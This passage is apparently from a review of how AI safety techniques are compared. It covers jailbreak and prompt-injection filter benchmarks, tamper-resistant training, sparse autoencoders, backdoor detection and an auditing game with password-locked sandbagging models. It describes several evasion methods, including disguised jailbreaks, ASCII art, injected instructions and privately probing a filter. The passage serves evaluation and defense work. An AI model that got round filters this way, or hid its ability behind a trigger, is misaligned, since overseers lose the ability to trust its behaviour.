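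PriorityGoal, which instructs the model to put safety before helpfulness, seems a good compromise on Mistral and was the best defense on DeepSeek's model. On Llama and Qwen it ranked 11th of 12 entries, counting the undefended model, and on Llama it raised the share of unsafe questions answered from 7.5 to 25.6 percent. These differences are a strong reason to repeat a comparison on several models. But Zhang and colleagues do not describe tuning the defenses to each model, so some of these failures may come from poor settings.

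The same doubt applies to PPL, which blocks text that is statistically unlike normal language. By Zhang and colleagues' own figures, PPL fully refused 43 to 45 percent of ordinary Open Assistant requests, depending on the model, compared with less than 3 percent without it. No general-purpose assistant could operate like that. This makes it hard to accept their claim that rule-based defenses such as PPL are often the safest default for these assistants because they add little overhead and preserve ability. A less strict threshold would presumably have reduced the refusals.

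### Luck and skill

The Mistral results put PPL ahead of no defense by half a percentage point. The paper's text mentions 250 unsafe questions and 200 harmless ones, but its percentages fit the reverse, so half a point is a single question out of 200. For a share *p* measured on *n* questions, the usual 95 percent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 28 percent measured on 200 questions, the margin of error is about plus or minus 6 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 7,700 questions. A tester who gives both techniques the same questions can often use fewer by comparing only the questions where the results differ. Still, a difference on one question is no evidence that PPL helps. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure without a margin of error.

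Testing only a few models can cause similar mistakes. Among the first seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, those that were better at recognizing harmless records on R-Judge tended to be worse at resisting harmful tasks on another benchmark. The correlation of −0.64 looked like a real trade-off, but with 18 models it was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

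Training methods also need repeated runs, because the same method produces a slightly different model each time. Li trained models with DPO, a standard method for learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and with 19 variants of it, running each method five times. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about one of 19 equally good variants would appear to differ from DPO by luck. Li therefore used a stricter threshold of about 0.26 percent, and no variant significantly beat DPO. The best variant led by 4.1 points but did not meet the threshold, and with only five runs per method, the study could have missed a real improvement. Li also found that a software error had made some supposedly separate runs identical, so those repeats did not measure how much results vary by luck.

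### An opponent who knows the defense

The requirements described so far would be enough for a technique that nobody tries to defeat, such as a way to improve calibration, but filters and refusal training have to withstand people who try to get past them. Defenses that pass fixed tests have often done much worse against opponents who adapt. Yet 89 percent of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed use fixed data. Keeping the test items private prevents developers from tuning a technique to them, but the items still do not adapt to a defense.

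This also limits what Zhang and colleagues could find out. They tested undisguised unsafe questions, although most of the defenses were designed to stop jailbreaks. SmoothLLM's tiny benefit in the table is therefore weak evidence about how well it stops them.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026, treats comparison and robustness as separate claims that need different tests. For a controlled comparison, OpenAI recommends fixing the tasks, the scoring and the budget. The harness, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and memory, should be either the same throughout or one of a standard set chosen in advance. For a claim that safeguards are robust, the tester should look for the strongest credible attack that the relevant kind of opponent could make. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its products, and it asks them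 to include its own software, Codex, when they test what its models can do. The playbook discusses whole systems rather than individual techniques, but the distinction between comparison and robustness applies to both.

A single test can seldom both compare defenses fairly and show how robust each one is, because the strongest attack on one defense is rarely the strongest on another. If every defense faces the same attacks, the scores are comparable, but a defense may rank first only because those attacks happened to be weak against it. If experts tailor their attacks to each defense, each result is better evidence of robustness, but differences between results partly reflect the experts' skill and luck with each defense.

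METR, one of OpenAI's examples, is a nonprofit that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. It uses shared tasks and scoring, and it retested models after changing its set-up to keep the results comparable. In another of OpenAI's examples, AISI's experts attacked the cyber safeguards of one model, GPT-5.5, and found a jailbreak that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. This result helps in judging those safeguards, but it does not show whether another developer's would have held.

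A tester can better serve both purposes by fixing the attackers' budget instead of their attacks, for example by giving the same team 40 hours against each defense. OpenAI warns that testing with too little effort supports only a claim about simple attacks, while too much effort can exaggerate how likely or severe a failure is. Expert time is also expensive, so with 11 defenses and six models it may be more practical to rank every defense on fixed tests and have experts attack only the few that do best.

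## Comparing filters and detectors

The most detailed comparison of filters so far is BELLS-O, from CeSIA and its partners. The November 2026 version covers 33 systems from 17 developers, five more systems than the version Waibl and colleagues presented in mid-2026. Some are specialized filters, mostly small models trained to recognize harmful content or attacks. The others are general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers asked whether a text was harmful. Using the 2025 version of BELLS, Mariaccia and colleagues found that general-purpose models used this way beat the commercial filters, but the newer results are more mixed.

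### How BELLS-O works

Waibl and colleagues tested systems on three tasks. In content moderation, a system reads a plain request or a model's answer and decides whether it is harmful. In jailbreak detection, the request is disguised, for example as a code or a role-playing story. In prompt injection detection, the system looks for instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a line on a web page that tells an AI assistant to forward its user's emails. The researchers ran most of the general-purpose models on all the tests, but ran nearly every specialized system only on the tests for its main use.

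| Test set | Harmful items | Harmless items | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain requests | 1,100 | 300 | Handwritten, existing datasets, language model |
| Model answers | 1,000 | 300 | Language model |
| In-house jailbreaks | 5,507 | 899 | 13 techniques applied to 720 plain requests |
| BET jailbreaks | 8,233 | 836 | Combinations of 148 small tricks applied to 11 requests |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 210 | Public dataset |
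| In-the-Wild | 1,364 | None | Public dataset of jailbreaks people have used |
| deepset | 263 | 399 | Public dataset of prompt injections |
| Malignant | 199 | 1,367 | Public dataset of prompt injections |

The harmful requests cover 11 categories, including cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech, with 100 requests in each. Two of the researchers approved every plain request and left out borderline cases. They checked the answers less closely, with one person reading 200 of the 1,000 harmful answers.

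BELLS-O reports four measures for each system: detection rate, false-positive rate, delay and cost. Waibl and colleagues object to merging such measures into one score, because a buyer who can accept only a tenth of a second of delay needs to see that measure separately. But according to CeSIA's *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)*, the live leaderboard ranks systems by an equal-weight mix of all four, though users can change the weights.

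Every general-purpose model received the same short instruction to answer 1 if the text was harmful and 0 if not, but this instruction suited some models better than others. In a trial on the plain requests, GPT-5.2 classified 93.9 percent correctly with the short instruction and 86.1 percent with a longer one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 74.5 to 84.5 percent with the longer instruction, so its place in the ranking understates what it can do. The researchers ran this trial on the same 1,400 requests that they later used for the ranking, not on separate practice data.

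Waibl and colleagues leave cases where a system gives no verdict out of the rates, which makes a system that often fails to answer look better than it is. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict on 19.7 percent of the plain requests. If a provider's own safety system blocks a request, BELLS-O counts the block as a harmful verdict. Counting these blocks raises Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate on disguised requests from 3.5 percent to 14.4 percent.

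### Repeats and paired tests

The researchers ran content moderation five times for nearly every system. Accuracy hardly changed between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.74 percentage points. The main uncertainty comes from the limited number of test items, and rerunning the same items does not reduce it.

To decide whether one filter really beats another, Waibl and colleagues look only at the harmful items on which the two disagree. If the filters were equally good, each should win about half of these. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from half. When one filter alone catches *b* items and the other alone catches *c*, the test statistic is

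(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Qwen3Guard 8B, a specialized filter from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the highest detection rate on plain requests, at 94.9 percent. The specialized filter PolyGuard-Qwen and the general-purpose model Ministral 3B both averaged 92.9 percent. Qwen3Guard caught 34 requests that PolyGuard-Qwen missed and missed 12 that PolyGuard-Qwen caught, which gives a statistic of 9.6. It caught 46 that Ministral 3B missed and missed 25 that Ministral 3B caught, which gives 5.6.

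Waibl and colleagues compared ten pairs among the top five systems, so they divided the usual 5 percent significance threshold by ten. A difference is then significant only if the test statistic is at least about 7.9. By this standard, PolyGuard-Qwen is significantly worse than the leader, while Ministral 3B, which has the same average as PolyGuard-Qwen, stays in the leading group. The test found no clear difference between the leader and the others in this group, but that doesn't prove they are equally good.

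The jailbreak tests provide less evidence than one would expect from the number of prompts. The researchers ran them only once, and the 8,233 harmful BET prompts are all variations on ten requests. They estimate that this overlap makes the variance about 53 times as large as it would be for unrelated prompts, so the set is worth roughly 155 independent ones. They widen their margins of error to account for this.

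### Ordinary harmful content

The best specialized filters and the best general-purpose models perform about equally well at detection on plain requests and model answers. The table shows the leading group for plain requests and selected systems for the other two tasks.

| Task | System | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Delay (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialized | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
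| Plain requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| Plain requests | Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialized | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5 mini | General | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | Specialized | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Specialized | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 |
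| Prompt injection | gpt-oss-120b | General | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 |

The practical advantage of specialized filters is speed. The typical filter was about five times as fast as the typical general-purpose model, but part of that gap is network time, which affects only systems that run on a provider's servers. Among those systems, the specialized ones were still about three times as fast.

The cost of a filter depends largely on how a company runs it. Qwen3Guard 8B costs about 13 cents per 1,000 requests when it handles them one at a time on a rented graphics processor, which is twice the cost of using gpt-oss-120b through a provider. A busy service can process hundreds of requests together, which lowers Qwen3Guard's cost to about 0.4 cents per 1,000.

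Results vary widely below the leading group. Meta's Llama Guard 4 detected 70.4 percent of the harmful requests, while Google's ShieldGemma 2B detected only 18.3 percent. A company that chose a filter by its developer's reputation could therefore end up with one that misses most harmful requests.

Qwen3Guard's leading result also depends on a setting. The model has three labels (safe, unsafe and controversial), and Waibl and colleagues counted "controversial" as harmful. If they had counted it as harmless, detection on plain requests would have been 82.3 percent instead of 94.9. The stricter setting caused no false alarms, but the test contains no borderline requests, where most false alarms would presumably occur. The zero in the table is therefore weak evidence of how often this setting would flag legitimate questions on sensitive subjects.

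Detection rates also vary by type of harm, which overall rates don't show. GPT-5.2 caught 89.5 percent of harmful requests overall but only 66.6 percent of those about self-harm. OpenAI's free moderation service caught 95 percent of requests that would endanger minors but 38 percent of those for scams, misinformation and other harmful manipulation. With 100 requests per category, the category rates have margins of error of up to about 10 points, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

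### Disguised requests

General-purpose models detect jailbreaks better overall than specialized detectors. Their median detection rate was higher on three of the four jailbreak sets, and their median false-positive rate was 14.2 percent, compared with 50.4 percent.

Lakera Guard, a commercial product, had the highest detection rate of any system, 95.3 percent. But it also flagged 81.9 percent of the harmless requests written in a suspicious form, such as an encoded request for a bread recipe. On plain harmless requests, its false-positive rate was 20.3 percent, still far too high for most products. CeSIA used Lakera Guard's default policy, and a more lenient one might have done better.

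The 81.9 percent is an average over three sets. Lakera Guard flagged 53.6 percent of the harmless prompts in the in-house set and about 96 percent in each of the other two. All 836 harmless BET prompts wrap the same sentence, so a third of the average depends on how often Lakera Guard flags that one sentence in different wrappers.

A seller could also object to the labels. BELLS-O tests for harmful intent, so it labels a harmless request as harmless even when the request is disguised. A bank might want to block every jailbreak attempt regardless of what the user asks for, since few honest customers would disguise a request to their bank. Many of the alarms that BELLS-O counts as false would be correct for that bank. CeSIA's labels make more sense for a general assistant, whose users write fiction and ask about programming.

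Specialized detectors did better than general-purpose models on only one set, In-the-Wild, which consists of jailbreaks that people have actually used. Their median detection rate there was 91.8 percent, compared with about 73 percent for general-purpose models, possibly because developers had trained the detectors on similar public prompts. The set contains no harmless prompts, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

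Newer or larger models were not reliably better at detection. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of models, each pair from the same family. In five pairs, the newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms, but in three of those five it also missed more attacks. For example, GPT-5.4 caught 86.4 percent of jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2, caught 90.5 percent.

No system did well against ASCII art, in which the attacker draws the letters of the request with keyboard symbols. Seventeen of the 19 systems caught fewer than half of these prompts. One of the other two, LLM Guard, caught all of them, but only because it flagged every ASCII drawing, harmless or not. It is hard to say how much the misses matter, because a chatbot that can't read the drawing can't follow the request, and BELLS-O never gives the jailbreaks to a chatbot.

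### Prompt injection

Two specialized detectors, Lakera Guard and PIGuard, clearly beat every general-purpose model at detecting prompt injection. PIGuard looks especially good, detecting 92.1 percent of injections with almost no false alarms.

There is reason to discount this lead, because the general-purpose models were still judging whether a text was harmful, and an injected instruction can be harmless. If a hidden line tells a model to ignore its task and write a poem, "not harmful" is a reasonable answer, but BELLS-O scores it as a miss. Nearly all of the lead comes from the deepset prompts, many of which are similarly mild. PIGuard caught 85.2 percent of the deepset prompts, and GPT-5.2 caught 36.5 percent. On the Malignant set, they caught 99.0 and 96.0 percent. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that a different instruction or dataset could change the ranking.

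PIGuard's training data may also have included some of the test items. *InjecGuard* (2024), the paper that introduced the detector under its earlier name, lists deepset's prompt-injection dataset among its sources of both harmless and malicious examples. If those examples included prompts that CeSIA later used, PIGuard's score on that dataset partly reflects memorization. Lakera Guard did even better on the same dataset, so the lead of specialized detectors doesn't depend on PIGuard alone. However, Lakera Guard also flagged 16 percent of the harmless deepset prompts.

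### The fingerprint problem

In an early run of BELLS-O, Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, caught about 97 percent of the harmful items, far more than any other system. Waibl and colleagues became suspicious of this result because they had used an uncensored Mistral model to write 380 of the 1,100 harmful requests.

They suspected a fingerprint, a statistical pattern in one model's writing that closely related models can detect. To remove it, they trained another model to make Mistral's phrasing more like a human's. They had the Mistral model paraphrase about 7,000 prompts written by people and trained the new model to recover the originals. Then they used it to rewrite the 380 requests.

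Ministral 3B's overall detection rate fell from about 97 to 94 percent, while no other system's rate changed materially. Only the 380 rewritten requests were different, so Ministral 3B's detection rate on those requests fell by roughly 9 points.

The fingerprint explanation is plausible, because other systems should also have missed more of the requests if the rewriting had only made them vaguer. But this result came from one model in one early run, and the researchers did not test for the fingerprint directly. They also included no harmless requests written by the Mistral model, so they couldn't tell whether Ministral 3B would have flagged those too.

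A later check compared how well each system detected the rewritten requests and the rest. Mistral-based systems scored 1.2 to 4.9 points higher on the rewritten ones, in line with the median gap of 2.8 points for all systems. The two Claude models had much larger gaps, of 12.2 and 19.6 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 had helped select the rewritten requests from a larger pool, and Waibl and colleagues cannot rule out that its selections favored requests that Claude models detect easily.

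The results for model answers are harder to check. The Mistral model wrote every answer in that set, and a different model then rewrote them all. The researchers assume that the rewriting worked, but there are no human-written answers for comparison. Ministral 3B, also from Mistral, has the highest detection rate on this set, 96.1 percent, so there is some reason to doubt its first place. Anyone who uses a language model to write test items should at least report scores separately by author, as BELLS-O does for plain requests.

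### How much zero false alarms can prove

Qwen3Guard 8B flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, but its true false-positive rate could still be around 1 percent. If the rate were 1 percent, the chance of no false positives in 300 independent prompts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Waibl and colleagues used a slightly different method and put the upper limit at 1.3 percent.

A true rate of 1 percent would matter a great deal in use. Suppose that a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and that the filter catches 94.9 percent of those:

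correct flags = 1,000 × 0.949 = 949

false alarms = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

share of flags that are correct = 949 / (949 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

Fewer than one flag in ten would be right. Qwen3Guard's true false-positive rate may be much lower, but 300 prompts are too few to tell. For half the flags to be right, the rate would have to be below about 0.095 percent. To show that with the same confidence, a tester would need to run about 3,150 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

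The result also depends on how common harmful requests are. Artificial Analysis used a dataset of real messages to a public chatbot demo, in which about 7 percent of the prompts were toxic. At that rate, the same filter would correctly flag 66,430 prompts and raise 9,300 false alarms, so 88 percent of its flags would be right. A public demo probably attracts more harmful requests than an accounting tool does, so a company needs to estimate how common they are in its own traffic before it can interpret a filter's score.

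The harm from a false flag also depends on what the company does next. Blocking 9,990 innocent users is serious, but a company could instead send every flagged prompt to a slower model for a second check. At BELLS-O's prices, checking all 10,939 flagged prompts with GPT-5.2 would cost about $5, though it would wrongly clear some of the harmful ones.

### GuardBench and other pooled datasets

BELLS-O uses a small, carefully chosen test set, while GuardBench, the Joint Research Centre's 2024 benchmark, combines 40 datasets. These include more than 30,000 English prompts and similar numbers in German, French, Italian and Spanish, so chance affects the ranking much less. GuardBench can also show whether a filter works outside English, which BELLS-O's content-moderation sets cannot do because they are almost entirely in English. IBM Research reported that its filters, which led the ranking, did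 well in the other languages despite being trained only on English data.

GuardBench leaves out much of what a buyer needs to know today. Waibl and colleagues note that it predates the current filters and leading general-purpose models, and that it reports neither cost nor delay. Its main score is F1, which doesn't show false alarms separately. *Poly-Guard* (2025) adds that GuardBench lacks fine-grained subject categories and inherits the limitations of the datasets it combines. *Poly-Guard* is another version of the GuardSet-X paper and is unrelated to the filter PolyGuard-Qwen.

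Some of those limitations concern labels, because each dataset defines harm in its own way. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) tries to fix this with GuardZoo, a pool of 32,460 items from nine datasets, sorted into 15 shared categories. Several language models checked the labels, and human reviewers settled difficult cases. This process makes the pool more consistent but takes more work, which may be why GuardZoo is smaller than GuardBench.

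A pool can also bias a comparison toward one kind of error. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (2026) tested 14 filters on 79,331 items from four datasets and concluded that detection is the critical measure, because missing harmful content is riskier than a false alarm. Ranking filters by detection may be right for a crisis helpline, but it is a bad general rule because it would make Lakera Guard the best jailbreak detector in BELLS-O.

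ShieldGemma 2B's results vary widely between benchmarks. Its F1 score on GuardBench's English prompts is 77 percent, which means it caught at least 63 percent of the harmful ones, but it caught 18.3 percent of the harmful plain requests in BELLS-O. Two likely reasons are that ShieldGemma judges each text against a written guideline supplied by the tester and that, as Artificial Analysis notes, it is advertised as covering only four categories of harm. In BELLS-O it caught 58 percent of requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but none of those about cyberattacks or privacy.

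### What fixed test sets cannot show

Waibl and colleagues call BELLS-O a snapshot and list several things it does not test. It contains no real traffic or borderline requests, and its plain requests are mostly short and direct. The researchers expect borderline requests to raise false-positive rates for both kinds of system and narrow the gap between them, but have not measured this.

BELLS-O also tests filters on only one message at a time. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker starts with innocent questions and uses the model's answers to work toward a forbidden one, so each message may look harmless on its own. AI agents present the same problem, since a filter may have to approve actions such as deleting a file or sending a payment. To test these cases properly, CeSIA would have to put a chatbot or agent behind each filter, and the results would also depend on that model.

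*SoK* (2025), a survey and comparison of jailbreak filters, includes some prompts from a multi-turn attack and counts an attack as successful only if it gets past both the filter and the model. This is closer to what a company wants to know about its own product than a test of the filter alone, but the score doesn't separate attacks the filter stopped from those the model refused.

The most important omission is probably the attacker who adapts to the filter. BELLS-O leaves out jailbreaks that a program has optimized against a particular chatbot, but attackers can also optimize against the filter. *Poly-Guard* improves on this by including examples designed to probe the point at which filters change their verdict, though developers can train on those examples once they are public. CeSIA kept the full dataset of an earlier BELLS private partly to prevent this kind of gaming, according to its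 *Frequently Asked Questions*. Even when the dataset is private, an attacker can study the filter itself. Qwen3Guard 8B is free to download, so anyone with a suitable computer can test thousands of versions of a request on it unobserved and send only one that passes.

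## Comparing training methods and internal tools on open models

Comparing training methods requires retraining a model, and comparing tools that read or adjust a model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing text) requires recording that activity. Companies that offer a model only as an online service seldom let outsiders do either, so nearly all public comparisons of these techniques use models with open weights. TrojAI, an American government program on sabotaged AI models, started testing language models only after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

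### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI and AISI compared two ways to keep a model from knowing about biological threats: filtering the training data and suppressing the knowledge afterward. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, using 550 billion tokens of text for each model.

The filter began with a list of keywords such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, the researchers removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8 percent of the main training data. In a milder version, they used a small classifier in the last stage of training to restore the flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

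The researchers mainly compared against circuit breaking, the CAIS method for interrupting harmful output. They applied it to the unfiltered model, both alone and with latent adversarial training, which involves disturbing the model's internal activity to provoke bad behavior and training the model against that behavior.

They measured knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. This left 868 questions. They also used a second format, with 1,076 questions, in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

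Before retraining, the methods worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple choice and filtering slightly better in the other format, and neither did much harm to the models' general knowledge. The researchers then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of biology text, over about 10,000 steps, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the circuit-breaking models. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

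Filtering gave less protection when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract in each prompt. The filtered models answered well, as they presumably would with a search tool. Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract. Combining the two methods gave the broadest protection, but no model withstood retraining combined with a helpful abstract.

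Ten thousand steps of retraining is also not much of an obstacle. It took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and an attacker who can pay for that can probably pay for more. EleutherAI argues that good training data would be harder to get than computing power, because the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce even though they are fairly harmless. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need.

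There is less reason to expect filtering to work on behavior. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to attack. EleutherAI suggests that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any specific knowledge. The comparison was also not third-party, because the team that ran it had designed the filter.

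### Safeguards that retraining removes

Most tamper-resistant safeguards leave the knowledge in place and try to make the model's refusals permanent. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that no safeguard they tested did this reliably. They attacked 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each attack on each model. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

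These scores count only attacks that lowered the model's result on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, an attack can get a high harmfulness score even if it badly damages the model. In one case, the attack that maximized the score for Qwen3-8B cut the model's knowledge result from 59 to 18 percent, and a model that damaged might be of little use to a criminal.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses to three models. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average score under malicious attacks was 0.85 with no defense. Four of the defenses (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) changed it by 0.04 or less, and a fifth, TAR, lowered it to 0.79. The other two badly damaged the Llama models' general knowledge and still left them with scores of at least 0.70.

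TAR's inventors had released their own version of the same Llama model, and it had a better worst-case score, 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

Poor tuning doesn't explain these failures. The researchers first used the settings from each defense's original paper, then tuned two of the defenses against a weaker attack. Tuning helped a lot in some cases. Booster cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under the weaker attack. But under the full attack, every version of both defenses still scored at least 0.82.

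Hossain and colleagues measured whether a model complies with harmful requests, while EleutherAI measured whether it has the knowledge to answer. Nobody ran data filtering and these seven defenses through the same test, so the two studies don't show that filtering beat the defenses.

### Steering and reading a model

Internal tools aim to detect a concept in a model's activity or to change how strongly it influences the output. A developer might use one to notice deception, for instance, or to suppress it. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits the model's activity into features, each of which ideally corresponds to one readable concept such as baseball. In its basic form, training minimizes

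‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

*x* is the original activity, *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and *h* lists how active each feature is. The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2. For steering, they asked the model to follow ordinary instructions while each method pushed it to bring in a concept. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. They combined the three with a harmonic mean:

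score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer that gets 2, 2 and 1 points on the three measures scores 1.5 overall, and a zero on any measure makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well just by making the model repeat the word "baseball".

For detection, they tested how well each method distinguished texts with a concept from texts without it. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

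| Method | How it works | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Describes the concept in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Trains small adjustments to internal activity | 0.741 | Not tested |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added parameters | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one pattern of activity for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | Subtracts average activity without the concept from average activity with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
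| Sparse autoencoder | Uses the feature whose existing label names the concept | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, reselected | Uses the feature that best fits labeled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Sparse autoencoders did poorly on both tasks, but for different reasons. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to choose the feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the detection problem therefore came from the features' labels, which another language model had written, rather than from the features themselves. Using the features that were better for detection did not improve steering.

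The detection test may also be too easy to rank the leading methods. A program that only counted words in the text, without looking inside the model, scored 0.914. A language model had written the examples of each concept, and they probably contained telltale words.

Wu and colleagues invented ReFT-r1, which beat every other internal tool at steering, but they reported that prompting did better still. Nobody in this test was trying to defeat the steering, which limits how far the result applies to safety. A user who can jailbreak a model may also be able to get it to ignore a prompt.

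Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the test treated sparse autoencoders unfairly. They matched features to user-assigned tags on Stack Exchange posts and kept at most the 50 best matches at a time. With these features, steering came close to LoRA's score but still trailed prompting. They add that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train chatbots to follow instructions. The source of that advantage doesn't matter to a developer choosing a method, though it would be a good objection if the test were comparing theories of how models work.

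The new result is also narrower, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested autoencoders on concepts where success was likely. They kept only features that matched a tag well and strongly affected the model's output. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from an existing list without filtering them this way. Together, the studies suggest that autoencoders can steer fairly well when a suitable feature exists and someone has the labeled data to find it, though someone with that data could also use LoRA.

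### Do quality scores predict usefulness?

Developers of sparse autoencoders usually judge a new design by how well it reconstructs the model's activity with a given number of active features. A common measure replaces the real activity with the reconstruction and checks how much worse the model becomes at predicting text:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal prediction error, H* is the error with the reconstruction and H₀ is the error with the activity set to zero. If these are 2, 2.4 and 10, the autoencoder has recovered 95 percent of the loss.

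Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested whether this predicts anything useful. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. With fewer than 100 active features, a design called Matryoshka came fifth of seven on reconstruction. Yet within the usual range it did best on five of the eight measures, mostly those that test whether it keeps separate concepts apart. Unlike the other designs, it learns broad and narrow concepts in nested layers. A developer who went by reconstruction alone would have rejected it. (Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the benchmark, also helped invent the winning design.)

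The replacement measures have problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who helped build the original benchmark, audited six of its current measures. To learn which autoencoders were good, Chanin trained 35 of them on artificial activity made from 16,384 known features, and also built a perfect one directly from those features.

Two measures failed badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for example that all doctors are men, and tests whether deleting a few features removes that association. Of the 35 trained autoencoders, 11 scored higher than the perfect one. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting the features for one concept leaves other concepts alone. At the standard setting, its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the autoencoders' true quality. On a real language model, with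 500 features deleted, scores on both measures fell as training went on, when they should have risen.

The two failed measures were among the five that Matryoshka had led, which weakens the evidence for it. It still led on the other three, one of which Chanin did not audit. The broader finding that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee usefulness doesn't depend on the two failed measures alone.

Even the sounder measures do not reliably detect small improvements. Chanin trained four similar versions of Matryoshka three times each, and on several measures a different version scored best in each round of training. The most reliable measure used 113 datasets, while the version it improved on used five, so the remedy may largely be more test data.

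### Finding planted triggers

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. A sabotaged vision system might read every stop sign correctly except those with a small yellow sticker. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran the TrojAI program from 2020 to find ways of detecting such flaws in finished models. The task is realistic because many organizations use models that someone else trained and can't inspect the training data.

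TrojAI is the closest of these projects to a pure third-party test. University and company teams built detectors and submitted them as software. NIST ran the detectors on models the teams could not see, some of which contained trojans, and published a leaderboard that outsiders could also enter. The teams could not tune a detector to the test models or choose which results to report. Successive rounds covered image recognition, language tasks, game-like control problems and eventually large language models.

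The two leading approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that reliably causes the same mistake. In the stop sign example, it might find a small patch that changes how the model classifies almost any sign. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the test models grew, but it needs far more computing power.

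Neither approach was a general solution. Detectors that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting them took the teams substantial work. Removing a trojan without harming the model remains an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

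### Finding hidden ability

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game that AISI ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which were sandbagging (hiding their ability) and on which tests.

The red team made two sandbaggers from Llama 3.3 70B by training it to imitate a much weaker model unless it received a password. One, named Cedar, underperformed on most tests, and its password was a string of otherwise unused symbols. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks, and its password was a list of available tools indented by two spaces instead of four. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd behaviors to cause false alarms.

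The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors trained on internal activity. It then had 80 more hours in which it could also retrain the models. The table shows how likely the team thought sandbagging was after each phase.

| Model | Truth | Before retraining | After retraining |
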